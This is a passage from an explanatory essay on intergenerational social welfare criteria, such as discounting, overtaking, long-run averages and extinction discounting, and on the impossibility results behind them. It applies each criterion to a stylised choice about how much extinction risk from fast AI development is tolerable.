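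Only 101 generations have traded places, so by anonymity the new stream is as good as the old one. Using the block of 1,000 instead gives generation 0 the same gain, and each member of the block loses only 0.001. With the block of a million, each loses only a millionth. The longer the block, the closer the new stream is to one in which generation 0 has 1 and nobody has lost anything. By Pareto, that stream is better than the original, but by continuity it cannot be, because none of the streams approaching it is better than the original.

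This argument depends on continuity. Giving it up is a loss, because an arbitrarily small error in measuring everyone's welfare can then reverse a ranking. But how much continuity requires depends on how we define closeness between streams. In the example, the distance between two streams is the largest difference for any one generation. Diamond also used a weaker notion of closeness, under which differences in the remote future hardly matter. Suppose a single generation has 1 and the rest have 0. By anonymity, all such streams are equally good, whether that generation is number 0, 10 or a million. But under the weaker notion, these streams approach one in which everyone has 0 as that generation moves further into the future, so continuity implies that they are no better than that stream. Adopting this version of continuity therefore already assumes that the remote future matters less.

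Chichilnisky and colleagues report that Arrow called the clash the "strong" argument for discounting and the worry about excessive sacrifice the "weak" one. They avoid the clash by weighting generations by their chance of existing, so that the expected number of people is finite.

### Rankings without a score

Without continuity, a complete ranking can satisfy both strong Pareto and anonymity, as Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) sketches his argument. One stream counts as better than another if, after a finite number of swaps, it is at least as good for every generation and better for some. This leaves many pairs unranked, but a lemma proved by Edward Szpilrajn in 1930 guarantees that some complete ranking agrees with every comparison already made.

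Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no such ranking can be represented by a numerical score, even if each generation's utility can only be 0 or 1. Their proof pairs the generations one-to-one with the fractions between 0 and 1. For any number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which generations with fractions below r have utility 1 and the rest have 0. Let z(r) be the same stream with one more generation raised to 1. By Pareto, z(r) would have to score higher than x(r), which leaves a gap between the two scores.

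Now take a larger number s. Infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so x(s) gives 1 to infinitely many generations that have 0 in x(r). If the extra generation in z(r) is not one of these, we can swap its 1 with the 0 of a generation that is. By Anonymity and Pareto, x(s) must then score higher than z(r), so the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r. Every number between 0 and 1 therefore has a separate gap, and each gap contains a fraction. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no such score can exist.

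Without a score, as Dubey and colleagues note, economists cannot find the best policy by the usual method of maximising a function subject to constraints. One remedy is to weaken Pareto, and they report how far it must go:

- A score remains impossible even if gains have to count only when infinitely many generations share them.
- It remains impossible if gains have to count only when the proportion of generations gaining, measured over longer and longer periods, keeps returning close to 100%, even if it falls far below that in between.
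- It becomes possible if gains have to count only when that proportion stays above some fixed positive level, as when every second generation gains, and there are finitely many levels of utility. With infinitely many levels it is impossible again.

For the choice about AI, this gives up too much. If humanity survives, only generations 0 and 1 do better under FAST than under SLOW. A version of Pareto that requires infinitely many winners would give their gains no weight, which would remove the reason for choosing FAST.

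### Rankings that nobody can write down

A planner without a score would still need a rule for comparing streams, and the proof that a complete ranking exists doesn't give one. It uses Szpilrajn's lemma, which depends on the axiom of choice. This axiom lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many choices have been made without giving a rule for making them. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that no complete, anonymous, Paretian ranking could be explicitly described. Zame and Luc Lauwers confirmed this with separate proofs.

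Zame's proof starts with two streams drawn at random, with every utility from 0 to 1 equally likely for each generation. If a ranking is complete, anonymous and satisfies even weak Pareto, the probability that the first stream is at least as good as the second is undefined. To see why, suppose it were defined. A finite number of swaps never changes the ranking, and by a standard theorem, any event unaffected by such swaps has probability 0 or 1. Each stream is equally likely to be the better one, and they cannot both be better, so each has probability 0 of being better. The two streams would therefore tie with probability 1.

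It follows that some stream S ties with almost every other stream. But in more than half of all streams, every generation can be made slightly better off. Raising these streams by amounts fixed in advance gives another set that contains more than half of all streams. By weak Pareto, if a stream tied with S before it was raised, the raised version is better than S. So more than half of all streams do not tie with S, which contradicts the claim that almost all do.

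Mathematicians call a set with no definite probability of this kind non-measurable. Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that nobody can prove that non-measurable sets of real numbers exist from the standard axioms of mathematics if the axiom of choice is replaced by a weaker form, which is enough for nearly all of economics. Nobody can therefore prove from those axioms that Svensson's rankings exist. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a particular ranking and prove that it meets the requirements.

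Lauwers (2010) showed that such a ranking would yield a different non-constructive object, a non-Ramsey set. This is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it. His result holds even with only two levels of utility, so rounding welfare to a coarser scale does not avoid the problem.

Zame had also claimed that any anonymous ranking, complete or not, must leave almost all pairs of streams tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) disproved this in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* by adapting Svensson's construction to give a complete, anonymous and Paretian ranking. In this ranking, two streams tie only if a finite number of swaps turns one into the other, which has probability zero. Zame had mistakenly treated non-measurable sets as if their sizes added up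 in the usual way. His other theorems stand, as Greinecker and Nielsen explain in a correction for the journal that published his paper.

The correction has limited practical importance. Zame's claim still holds for rankings whose verdicts have definite probabilities. These include overtaking and long-run averages, which therefore rank neither option above the other in almost all randomly drawn pairs. Nobody can write down the decisive ranking that Greinecker and Nielsen found. But real policies do not produce utilities at random, and a rule that fails on most random pairs may well rank the pairs a government faces.

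Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*, obtained a more encouraging result by requiring aversion to inequality instead of anonymity. Their main condition, Strong Equity, favours any change that helps the worse-off of two generations and harms the better-off one, as long as the worse-off one remains worse off. For example, it ranks (0.3, 0.5, …) above (0.2, 0.9, …) when all other generations are unaffected, although the first generation gains only 0.1 and the second loses 0.4.

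If utility has finitely many levels, such as whole hundredths, there is an explicit complete ranking that satisfies both Strong Equity and strong Pareto. To compare two streams, start at the lowest level and find the first generation that is at that level in one stream but not in the other. The stream in which that generation is higher is better. If there is no such generation, repeat the comparison at the next level. This method fails on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, where any complete ranking that satisfies both conditions again implies the existence of a non-Ramsey set.

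The explicit ranking also fails anonymity. It places (1, 0, 1, 1, …) above (0, 1, 1, 1, …) because the comparison starts with generation 0. A coarser welfare scale can therefore make inequality aversion workable, but not equal treatment of dates.

### What the requirements settle about FAST and SLOW

If humanity is certain to survive, Pareto alone ranks FAST above SLOW, since generations 0 and 1 gain and nobody loses.

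If extinction is certain under FAST, and generations that never exist count as 0, FAST gives (0.60, 0, 0, …) and SLOW gives (0.50, 0.60, 0.90, …). Pareto alone cannot rank these, because generation 0 does better under FAST and later generations do better under SLOW. But by anonymity, SLOW is equally as good as (0.60, 0.50, 0.90, …), which swaps its first two utilities. This matches FAST for generation 0 and is higher for every later generation, so SLOW is better by Pareto. The argument uses one swap and no discounting or summing, but it depends on the disputed assumption that generations that never exist count as 0.

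Goodman and Lederman's preferred ranking gives the same result. It adds up the differences between two streams and ranks them only if the order of addition does not matter. FAST is ahead by 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 if survival is certain, but falls behind without limit if extinction is certain.

The difficulty is in weighing the two outcomes. Let a, b and c be the scores of survival under FAST, SLOW, and extinction under FAST, ranked from best to worst. The tolerated risk is then (a − b)/(a − c). Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give a tolerated risk of 50%, while scores of 101, 100 and 0 give about 1%. Both sets of scores satisfy Pareto and anonymity for these three streams, because those requirements fix only the order of the scores, while the tolerated risk depends on the gaps between them.

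Averaging each generation's utility before comparing streams does not resolve this either. At p = 0.10, FAST becomes (0.60, 0.81, 0.81, …) and SLOW is (0.50, 0.60, 0.90, …). No finite number of swaps makes one at least as good as the other for every generation. Some of the complete rankings that Svensson proved to exist therefore place FAST higher, and others place SLOW higher.

### What each family of criteria gives up

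*Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024) surveys many ways to handle these conflicts, including overtaking, averages and a focus on the worst-off. The table compares these with discounting and the mixed criteria. It omits criteria of fairness under risk because they differ mainly in how they rank gambles, and none of the requirements above covers that.

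| Criteria | Main requirement given up | How this shows |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted utilitarianism | Anonymity | At β = 0.5, (1, 0, 0, …) scores 1 and (0, 1, 0, …) scores 0.5 |
| Overtaking | Completeness, and with it a numerical score | Two streams can exchange the lead for ever |
| Long-run averages | Pareto | Raising generation 0 from 0 to 1 leaves the average unchanged |
| Extinction discounting | Coverage of every possible future | Equal treatment works only if the expected population is finite |
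| Maximin | Pareto and stationarity | (0.5, 0.9, 0.9, …) ties with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …) |
| Chichilnisky's sustainable preferences | Anonymity and stationarity | Part of the weight falls with time and part stays with the far future |
| Hybrid criteria | Separability or stationarity, depending on the version | A generation's weight depends on how well off the others are |
| Svensson's complete rankings | Continuity, a numerical score and an explicit description | Their existence depends on the axiom of choice |

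## Equal weights without an end date: overtaking and long-run averages

The most direct way to treat generations equally is to add up their utilities without discounting. A planner can avoid infinite sums by comparing two utility streams' totals up to generation 10, then generation 11, and so on, to see whether one eventually stays ahead. Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker each proposed a criterion of this kind in 1965.

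### Comparing running totals

Under the overtaking criterion, one stream is at least as good as another if, from some generation onwards, its running total is never lower. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, explains this as agreement among finite societies. If humanity ended at generation T, a utilitarian would compare totals up to T. Overtaking ranks two streams when that comparison has the same result for every large enough T.

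David Gale's catching-up criterion of 1967 is slightly more lenient, because it also allows a stream's running total to stay behind as long as the gap shrinks to zero. For example, (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, …) and (0, 0.5, 0.25, …) both add up to 1, but the first stream's running total is ahead by 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and so on. Overtaking therefore ranks the first stream higher, while catching up treats the two as equally good. The two rules agree about FAST and SLOW. These definitions follow *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018), though some economists call von Weizsäcker's rule "catching up".

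According to a theorem in the forum post *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, any ranking that satisfies four axioms agrees with overtaking wherever overtaking gives an answer. The first two axioms are strong Pareto and anonymity. Under the third, if two streams differ in only finitely many generations, adding the same amounts to both does not change their ranking. Under the fourth, one stream is better than another overall if it is better when both are cut off at generation T, for every T.

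A small example shows why these axioms lead to comparing totals. The streams (0.3, 0.7, …) and (0.5, 0.5, …) are the same from generation 2 onwards. Subtracting 0.2 from generation 1 in both leaves (0.3, 0.5, …) and (0.5, 0.3, …), which differ by one swap, so by anonymity they are equally good. Adding the 0.2 back does not change the ranking, so the original streams are equally good too, because only their total matters. The fourth axiom then extends this result from finitely many generations to an endless stream.

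The result depends mainly on the third axiom. Anyone who thinks badly off generations have a stronger claim would reject it, because adding 0.2 to generation 1 can change which generation is worse off.

### Running the example

After any generation T from 1 onwards, the running total for SLOW is 0.2 + 0.9T. For FAST it is 0.6 + 0.9T if humanity survives and 0.6 if it does not, so the expected total is 0.6 + 0.9(1 − p)T. SLOW therefore leads by

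0.9pT − 0.4.

The table gives SLOW's lead at several horizons. A minus sign means that FAST is ahead.

| Up to generation | If humanity survives FAST | If FAST causes extinction | Expected lead, p = 0.10 | Expected lead, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.50 | −0.31 | −0.391 |
| 4 | −0.40 | 3.20 | −0.04 | −0.364 |
| 5 | −0.40 | 4.10 | 0.05 | −0.355 |
| 45 | −0.40 | 40.10 | 3.65 | 0.005 |
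| 100 | −0.40 | 89.60 | 8.60 | 0.500 |

At p = 0.10, SLOW is ahead from generation 5 onwards, which begins 150 years from now. At p = 0.01, it is ahead from generation 45, after 1,350 years. Even at p = one in a billion, SLOW moves ahead after about 444 million generations, or 13 billion years. The tolerated risk is therefore zero, and FAST ranks higher only if it carries no risk, in which case it is better by 0.40.

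The figure of 0.40 arises because SLOW is the survival stream of FAST delayed by one generation, with a generation at 0.50 inserted at the front. Under the Compensation Principle that Jonsson and Voorneveld propose, a society can accept such a delay if the inserted generation receives the stream's long-run average. Here that average is 0.90 and the inserted generation gets 0.50, so the delay causes a loss of 0.40. Each further generation of delay at 0.50 would add another 0.40. Unlike the loss from a given delay, which is fixed, the loss from extinction grows with every generation counted.

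With equal weights over an endless future, the tolerated risk is zero because FAST only brings the same gains sooner, which is a temporary advantage. If the alternative were never to have AI, the gains would be permanent, and FAST would rank higher at any risk below 44%, because its expected total would grow by 0.9(1 − p) per generation, compared with 0.5 without AI.

### Whether to compare expected totals

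Overtaking ranks streams without scoring them, so the earlier method for risky options, scoring each outcome and averaging the scores, does not work here. The calculation above instead averages the outcomes' totals at each horizon and then lets the horizon grow. This extension is natural because at any fixed horizon it is ordinary expected utilitarianism, but it is not required by the four axioms, which concern streams, not gambles.

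SLOW's expected lead of 0.05 at generation 5 averages a 90% chance of being behind by 0.40 and a 10% chance of being ahead by 4.10, so SLOW is probably behind at that point. If humanity would have survived FAST, SLOW never catches up, because generations 0 and 1 give up 0.40 between them and no later generation gains anything. At p = 0.01, the delay has a 99% chance of achieving nothing.

One response is to choose the option more likely to end up ahead. This rule would favour FAST at any risk below 50%, however much the future was worth, because it ignores the size of the loss. House insurance is not a mistake just because most people who buy it never make a claim.

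SLOW still wins in the end at every positive p if the planner is risk-averse about humanity's total welfare, meaning that each extra unit counts for less the larger the total already is. The 0.40 that FAST adds when humanity survives comes on top of an enormous total, so it counts for less than it would under risk neutrality, or at most as much. Only strong risk-seeking about the total would change the result.

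The tolerated risk is zero because the horizon is endless. If humanity were certain to end after generation T under either option, the tolerated risk would be 4/(9T), which is 4.4% for generation 10 and 0.44% for generation 100. If zero seems absurd, the assumption that the future never ends is the first thing to question, before the use of expected values.

### The long-run average

The long-run average, or Cesàro average, is the level that the average utility of the first T generations approaches as T grows. For SLOW it is 0.90. For FAST it is 0.90 if humanity survives and 0 if it does not. Because this criterion gives each outcome a score, we can take expected values as usual. At p = 0.10, FAST scores 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81.

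The long-run average again ranks SLOW higher at every positive p. At p = 0 it ranks the two options equally, even though FAST is then better for generations 0 and 1 and worse for nobody.

Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, identifies the axioms behind this criterion. Among streams that have a long-run average, ranking by that average is the only complete ranking that satisfies anonymity, continuity and these three conditions:

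- **Uniform Pareto.** A stream is better if every generation gains by at least some fixed amount.
- **One-generation additivity.** Adding the same amount to the same generation in both streams does not change their ranking.
- **Mean consistency.** Cut both streams off at generation T and give everyone afterwards the average of the generations up to T. If one stream is at least as good as the other in this comparison for every large enough T, it is at least as good overall.

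Nakamura keeps completeness and continuity, which overtaking lacks, by weakening Pareto to uniform Pareto. He regards the weakening as slight, but uniform Pareto does not apply to FAST's gains, because they go to only two generations.

The other axioms then imply that such gains are worthless. By the same argument as for (0.3, 0.7, …), a loss of 0.9 for generation 0 is exactly as bad as a loss of 0.0000009 for each of a million generations. Each generation's loss shrinks toward zero as more generations share it, so continuity implies that the original loss does not matter, as in the proof of Diamond's theorem.

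The same holds for any finite number of generations. *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (Chichilnisky 1996) raises this objection. If the first million generations (30 million years) have 0 and everyone after them has 0.90, the long-run average is 0.90. The criterion therefore ranks this outcome equal to 0.90 for everyone and above 0.89 for everyone. Used alone, it is hard to defend for any decision people alive today have to make. It is more plausible as one term in a mixed criterion that also gives weight to the present.

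Some streams have no long-run average. If one generation has 1, the next two have 0, the next four have 1, the next eight have 0 and so on, the running average keeps swinging between about one-third and two-thirds. Nakamura shows that if additivity holds for whole streams and not just single generations, the score of any bounded stream must lie between the lowest and highest levels to which its running average keeps returning. The score of this stream must therefore lie between one-third and two-thirds.

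Scores of this kind are special cases of Banach limits, which assign a limit to sequences that do not converge. A Banach limit is additive, does not change when the first term is dropped, and lies between the lowest and highest levels that the terms keep returning to. For the stream of lengthening blocks, Banach limits in general allow any score from 0 to 1, so Nakamura's axioms narrow the range considerably. His proof that such scores exist for all bounded streams uses the axiom of choice, and he leaves open whether the axiom is necessary. He also gives explicit complete rules that meet the weaker additivity condition. None of this affects FAST and SLOW, because their outcomes all have ordinary averages.

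The long-run average is also the limit of discounted utilitarianism as the discount factor β approaches 1, provided the discounted sum is multiplied by 1 − β so that a constant stream scores its own level. At β = 0.97, the scaled scores are 0.88 for SLOW and 0.80 for FAST, already close to their long-run averages of 0.90 and 0.81. Early gains vanish in the limit because FAST's early advantage of about 0.40 changes little as β rises, while the factor multiplying it, 1 − β, goes to zero.

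### Pairs that overtaking cannot rank

Chichilnisky calls the overtaking criterion "seriously incomplete" because it cannot rank two streams whose running totals keep passing each other. Jonsson and Voorneveld discuss the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and the stream (0.5, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), which is the first delayed by one generation with 0.5 inserted at the front. Their running totals always differ by 0.5, but which stream is ahead alternates with each generation, so the catching-up criterion cannot rank this pair either.

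Lauwers accepts such gaps as the result of taking an unbiased position, since every explicit rule that satisfies anonymity and Pareto has them. This is a reasonable defence of the criterion in principle, but it doesn't help a planner who must choose between two options it leaves unranked.

Jonsson and Voorneveld reduce the gaps with limit-discounted utilitarianism, which compares two streams by the difference between their discounted sums as β approaches 1, without the scaling that erases early gains. For the pair above, the difference goes to zero, so the streams are equally good. If the inserted generation had 0.4 instead of 0.5, the original would be better by 0.1. Whenever overtaking ranks one stream at least as high as another, so does this rule. It also gives the same result for the running example, with FAST better by 0.40 at p = 0 and SLOW better at any positive p.

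The rule still cannot rank every pair. Its inventors construct an exception using blocks of generations whose lengths grow extremely fast, though it is doubtful that anyone would ever face such a pair. Jonsson later studied Markov decision processes, in which a planner repeatedly chooses among options and chance partly determines what follows. According to *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, another forum post, he showed that limit-discounted utilitarianism can compare any two courses of action if there are finitely many options at each step. Most models an analyst would build of AI policy meet this condition, so incompleteness is the least serious objection to equal weights.

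A related complaint is that overtaking still favours earlier generations in some cases. It ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …), which Lauwers describes as a form of impatience. Jonsson and Voorneveld instead read the second stream as the first with a 0 inserted at the front, which makes it worse by the stream's average, 0.5. Their reading seems better because it explains the ranking by the loss from adding a generation at 0, not by a preference for early dates.

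### How much the present may have to give up

Arrow's objection that equal weights require too much of the present generation is strongest here, because benefits that last forever outweigh any finite sacrifice.

Under SLOW, generation 0 gives up only 0.1 and generation 1 only 0.3, but overtaking would recommend SLOW even if the losses were far larger. If generation 0 had 0 under SLOW instead of 0.50, SLOW would still be ahead from generation 11 onwards at p = 0.10. Overtaking would also recommend that humanity wait a thousand generations, or 30,000 years, at 0.50 to remove a 1% risk, although the gains would outweigh the losses only after generation 44,444.

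It can even recommend waiting forever. Suppose each generation of delay halves the remaining risk but never removes it. Each further generation of waiting loses 0.40 and improves the prospects of everyone afterwards, so waiting is always better than starting. But a society that always waits leaves every generation at 0.50, which is worse than starting immediately at any risk below 44%. As with Gale's endless cake, no best plan exists. The long-run average has the same problem.

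In his 1975 Nobel lecture, Koopmans was untroubled by refusing such sacrifices. He observed that discounting merely denies distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption because people today would have to consume much less to provide it: "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." This is persuasive when the sacrifice would make prosperous descendants more prosperous, but less so when, without it, they would have nothing or never exist.

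Lauwers replies that Arrow's argument assumes things never get worse over time. In his example, n generations hold back from cutting a forest and have a utility of 0.1, the next n cut at full capacity and have 1, and then the forest is gone and everyone has 0. If every generation instead cuts at a sustainable rate, each has 0.25. At β = 0.97, the discounter's best plan for exhausting the forest has n = 26 and a scaled score of 0.30, which beats the 0.25 from sustainable use. A lower discount rate makes n larger, but the forest is still exhausted. Overtaking prefers sustainable use, whose total utility is higher from about generation 115 onward. Sustainable use is also better for the first 26 generations, so in this case the discounter demands more sacrifice from the present.

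The example shows that discounting does not reliably protect anyone from sacrifice, but Arrow's worry about equal weights remains. Cowen and Parfit gave the better reply, which is that a ranking of outcomes does not determine how much a generation is obliged to give up. An analyst who relies on this reply needs a separate limit on what the present generation owes, and overtaking does not supply one.

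### Very small risks

Even if the benefit of going fast were a million times larger, the tolerated risk would still be zero, because the expected loss grows without limit. A supporter can answer that this is what an endless future is worth, and that people find it absurd because they cannot imagine so many generations. But at a risk of one in a billion, the verdict depends on people living 13 billion years from now, long after Earth has become uninhabitable. That ranking would reverse if humanity had only the next ten billion years, which makes it hard to have much confidence in it.

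A more immediate, practical difficulty arises if SLOW, which is assumed to carry no risk, has a one-off extinction risk of its own at the end of generation 0's period. The tolerated risk for FAST would then exactly equal that risk. A planner would have to choose the safer option, however small the margin, and could consider earlier benefits only if the risks were equal. If the true risks were 3.000% and 3.001%, the ranking would depend on a difference that no forecaster could detect. Even a small background hazard in every generation changes this, because it makes the expected sums finite and gives early benefits a definite weight against the risk.

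## Equal weights when any generation may be the last: extinction discounting

Overtaking allows no extra risk because it counts generations without end. But an asteroid or a supervolcano could end humanity whatever anyone decides about AI, and the sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable. Extinction discounting weights each generation's utility by the probability that the generation exists, and otherwise treats early and late generations alike. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a person's happiness is worth the same whenever they live, but he made an exception for the uncertainty about whether later people will exist. Chichilnisky and colleagues derive a precise rule from the same idea.

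### Choosing without knowing one's generation

They begin with a thought experiment that the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi devised independently. An impartial benefactor ranks policies as if the benefactor had an equal chance of becoming each member of society. In a society of n people, each person's expected utility therefore has weight 1/n. In Rawls's better-known original position, people also don't know who they will be, but they guard against the worst case, whereas the benefactor ranks policies by expected utility.

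The lottery cannot give everyone an equal chance when the number of people is unlimited, because equal chances cannot add up to 1. Chichilnisky and colleagues solve this by introducing a background hazard, a chance of extinction in each generation that no policy affects. They require the benefactor's chance of being a given person to be proportional to the probability that this person's generation exists.

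Suppose that all generations are the same size and the background hazard h is 3% per generation. Generation 0 certainly exists, generation 1 has a 97% chance of existing and generation 10 has a 74% chance. The benefactor then has a 3% chance of belonging to generation 0, 2.91% of belonging to generation 1 and 2.2% of belonging to generation 10. Dividing each figure by the generation's chance of existing gives 3% every time, and over the endless sequence the chances add up to 1. The benefactor's expected utility is therefore 3% of

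W = u₀ + (1 − h)u₁ + (1 − h)²u₂ + …

The constant 3% does not affect any ranking, so this is the discounted utilitarian sum with β = 1 − h. If the hazard changes over time, the weights are no longer powers of a single number, but each weight is still the probability that its generation exists.

### Conditions for a finite sum

The lottery exists only if the expected number of people who ever live is finite. At h = 3%, the expected number of generations is 1/h, or about 33, which is 1,000 years. But the expected number can be infinite even if extinction is certain. If generation 1 had a 1/2 chance of existing, generation 2 a 1/3 chance, generation 3 a 1/4 chance and so on, humanity would be sure to die out eventually, yet the expected number of generations would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. Population growth can also make the expected number of people infinite. At h = 3%, this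 would happen if the population grew for ever by more than 3.1% per generation, or about 0.1% a year.

Utility must also have an upper and a lower limit. If it could double in every generation, the weighted sum would be infinite despite the shrinking weights. Arrow had insisted on such limits for a different reason, which goes back to the mathematician Karl Menger. Without an upper limit, a gamble could give 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the gamble would be worth more than any certain outcome. In the running example, utility already has limits of 0 and 1.

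Finally, the rule needs a utility for people who never exist. Chichilnisky and colleagues set it at 0, which is also the provisional value in the running example.

### Why falling weights can be equal treatment

At h = 3%, the stream (1, 0, 0, …) scores 1 and (0, 1, 0, …) scores 0.97, because generation 0 is certain to enjoy its 1, while generation 1 has only a 97% chance of existing to enjoy it. The apparent violation of anonymity comes from this difference in probability, not from the dates. A benefit to generation 10, if it exists, counts as much as a 74% chance of the same benefit for generation 0, whereas pure time preference would still favour generation 0.

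The rule avoids Diamond's conflict because his theorem covers all endless streams, while Chichilnisky and colleagues consider only futures with a finite expected population. Their ranking of these futures is complete and continuous and satisfies Pareto. The proof with ever longer blocks no longer works, because it treats a gain of 1 for generation 0 as exactly cancelling tiny losses for a million later generations. With a background hazard, most of those generations will almost certainly never exist, so the exchange is an improvement.

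Earlier benefits still count for more, as Koopmans concluded, but the reason is that later generations are less likely to exist, rather than impatience. The weights also keep plans consistent over time. Each generation that comes to exist divides the weights of all its successors by the same survival probability, which leaves their relative weights unchanged. So even if the extinction hazard falls after fifty years, the reversals that Ramsey warned about do not occur, provided that everyone agrees on the hazard.

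### From the Stern Review to the running example

The Stern Review of climate economics applied this rule with a hazard of 0.1% a year, or 3% per generation. In the running example, both options face the background hazard, and p is the additional risk under FAST. Setting β = 1 − h in the baseline formula gives these results:

| Background hazard per generation | Expected generations after generation 0 | Value of the future at stake | Tolerated risk |
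|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 332 | 299.1 | 0.13% |
| 3% | 32.3 | 29.1 | 1.3% |
| 10% | 9.0 | 8.1 | 4.6% |
| 21% | 3.8 | 3.4 | 10.0% |

The arithmetic is the same as for discounted utilitarianism, but the value of β is now a factual question. Someone who would accept a 4.6% risk has to show that other dangers give humanity a 10% chance of extinction in each generation. To favour FAST in the base case, where p is 0.10, they would have to believe that humanity has at most a 50% chance of lasting three more generations even without the risk from AI.

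Nobody knows the background hazard well. The forum essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that at 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years, a chance that seems far too low. It also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high.

Suppose an analyst finds hazards of 3% and 0.3% per generation equally credible. The analyst should average the survival probabilities, not the hazards. The value at stake is then halfway between 29.1 and 299.1, and the tolerated risk is 0.24%. Averaging the hazards to 1.65% gives a tolerated risk of 0.74%, about three times the correct figure. The lower hazard largely determines the result because nearly all of the expected future comes from the case in which that hazard is correct.

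The same reasoning can reduce the tolerated risk almost to zero again. The essay suggests an admittedly subjective 5% or 10% chance that something, such as a benign superintelligence or the settlement of space, will secure humanity's long-term survival. A 5% chance of lasting a billion years would add about 1.5 million to the value at stake and reduce the tolerated risk to roughly one in four million. If there were any chance of lasting for ever, the expected population would be infinite and the rule would no longer apply. Extinction discounting therefore gives moderate answers only to people who are confident that the background hazard will persist, and it is hard to see what could justify that confidence.

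### Keeping the policy's own risk in the comparison

Chichilnisky and colleagues include only background dangers in the weights, not "new hazards that might arise because of foolish policy". Suppose an analyst overlooks this, adds a 10% extinction risk from AI to the discount rate, and uses that rate for both options. At h = 3%, FAST scores 26.8, which is correct, but SLOW drops from 29.3 to 26.4, so FAST ranks higher. FAST would rank higher whatever the AI risk p, because the analyst has applied to SLOW a risk that only FAST creates. For every generation t after generation 0, the correct probability that it exists is (1 − h)ᵗ under SLOW and (1 − p)(1 − h)ᵗ under FAST.

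Another mistake is to treat the risk from AI as recurring, which makes FAST look much too bad. The risk p arises only once, when AI arrives, whereas the hazard h, from events such as asteroid strikes, is present in every generation. Combining p and h into a permanent hazard of 12.7% per generation under FAST wrongly lowers its score from 26.8 to 6.8.

The theorem divides the weighted sum by the expected number of people, which doesn't affect the ranking if that number is the same for every option. If an analyst recalculates it for each option, the result is the average utility of the people who exist. At p = 0.10, that average is 0.890 for FAST and 0.879 for SLOW, and the tolerated risk rises from 1.3% to 58%, because people who never exist no longer count as a loss. When Chichilnisky and colleagues let policy affect who exists, they avoid this problem by keeping a fixed list of possible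 people and assigning 0 to those who never live.

The comparison should also count reductions in risk. If AI permanently ended all the background dangers, SLOW would expose humanity to them for one extra generation, adding a risk of about 3%. With a very long future ahead, FAST would then be worth choosing at any p below about 3%.

*Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy* (Tsur and Zemel 2008) models a growing economy in which greenhouse gases raise the chance of an abrupt catastrophe. The catastrophe permanently reduces consumption rather than causing extinction, but its hazard also adds to the discount rate. Emissions drive the hazard, so a planner who accounts for this does best to end emissions altogether at a finite date, even though a higher discount rate by itself weakens the case for early action. The risk then gradually disappears. In an unregulated market, households know the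 hazard but take it as given, and emissions rise to their maximum and stay there. An analyst who puts the risk from AI into a common discount rate makes the same mistake of taking the risk as given.

### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that acknowledging extinction risk makes people less willing to prevent it. In each period of their model, humanity has a chance M of going extinct, each person has a separate chance m of dying individually, and births replace some or all of the dead. They work out how strongly people with different objectives would discount the future if these risks were their only reason to.

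The table gives their discount factors for a population of constant size. The rates are illustrative and assume that 1% of people die each year.

| Objective | Discount factor | Rate at M = 0.1% | Rate at M = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A selfish individual's own utility | (1 − M)(1 − m) | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| The spread of a person's genes, if each birth passes on half of them | (1 − M)(1 − m)^0.5 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
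| The utility of a family line | 1 − M | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| The welfare of all humanity, in the long run | 1 − M | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A higher M increases discounting under every objective. Selfish people respond to it exactly as they would to a higher risk of their own death. For people who care about their descendants, children can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. The proportional effect is largest for a planner who cares about everyone. When M doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, a permanent benefit loses half its value for the planner but only about 8% for a selfish person.

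Growiec and Prettner infer from this that prevention becomes less attractive, though they do not model the choice of how much to spend on it. The inference is sound for investments that pay off later and leave M unchanged, such as a railway. It may also describe how people reason when they think extinction is beyond their control. But Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe a measure will lower the risk, and this exception covers every preventive measure worth proposing. In the running example, a higher p strengthens the case for SLOW. At h = 3%, the expected loss of future welfare under FAST is 2.9 when p is 10% and 5.8 when p is 20%, while the gain from going fast stays at 0.39.

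A version of the paradox remains for dangers that SLOW does not remove. If the background hazard is 10% instead of 3%, avoiding a 10% risk from AI saves 0.8 instead of 2.9. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, finds the same pattern in a model where every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, because halving a higher risk removes more risk but protects a shorter future. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a tenth as much when it starts at 20% as when it starts at 2%.

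A defender of extinction discounting can accept this result, which follows from taking the other dangers seriously. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on safety. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

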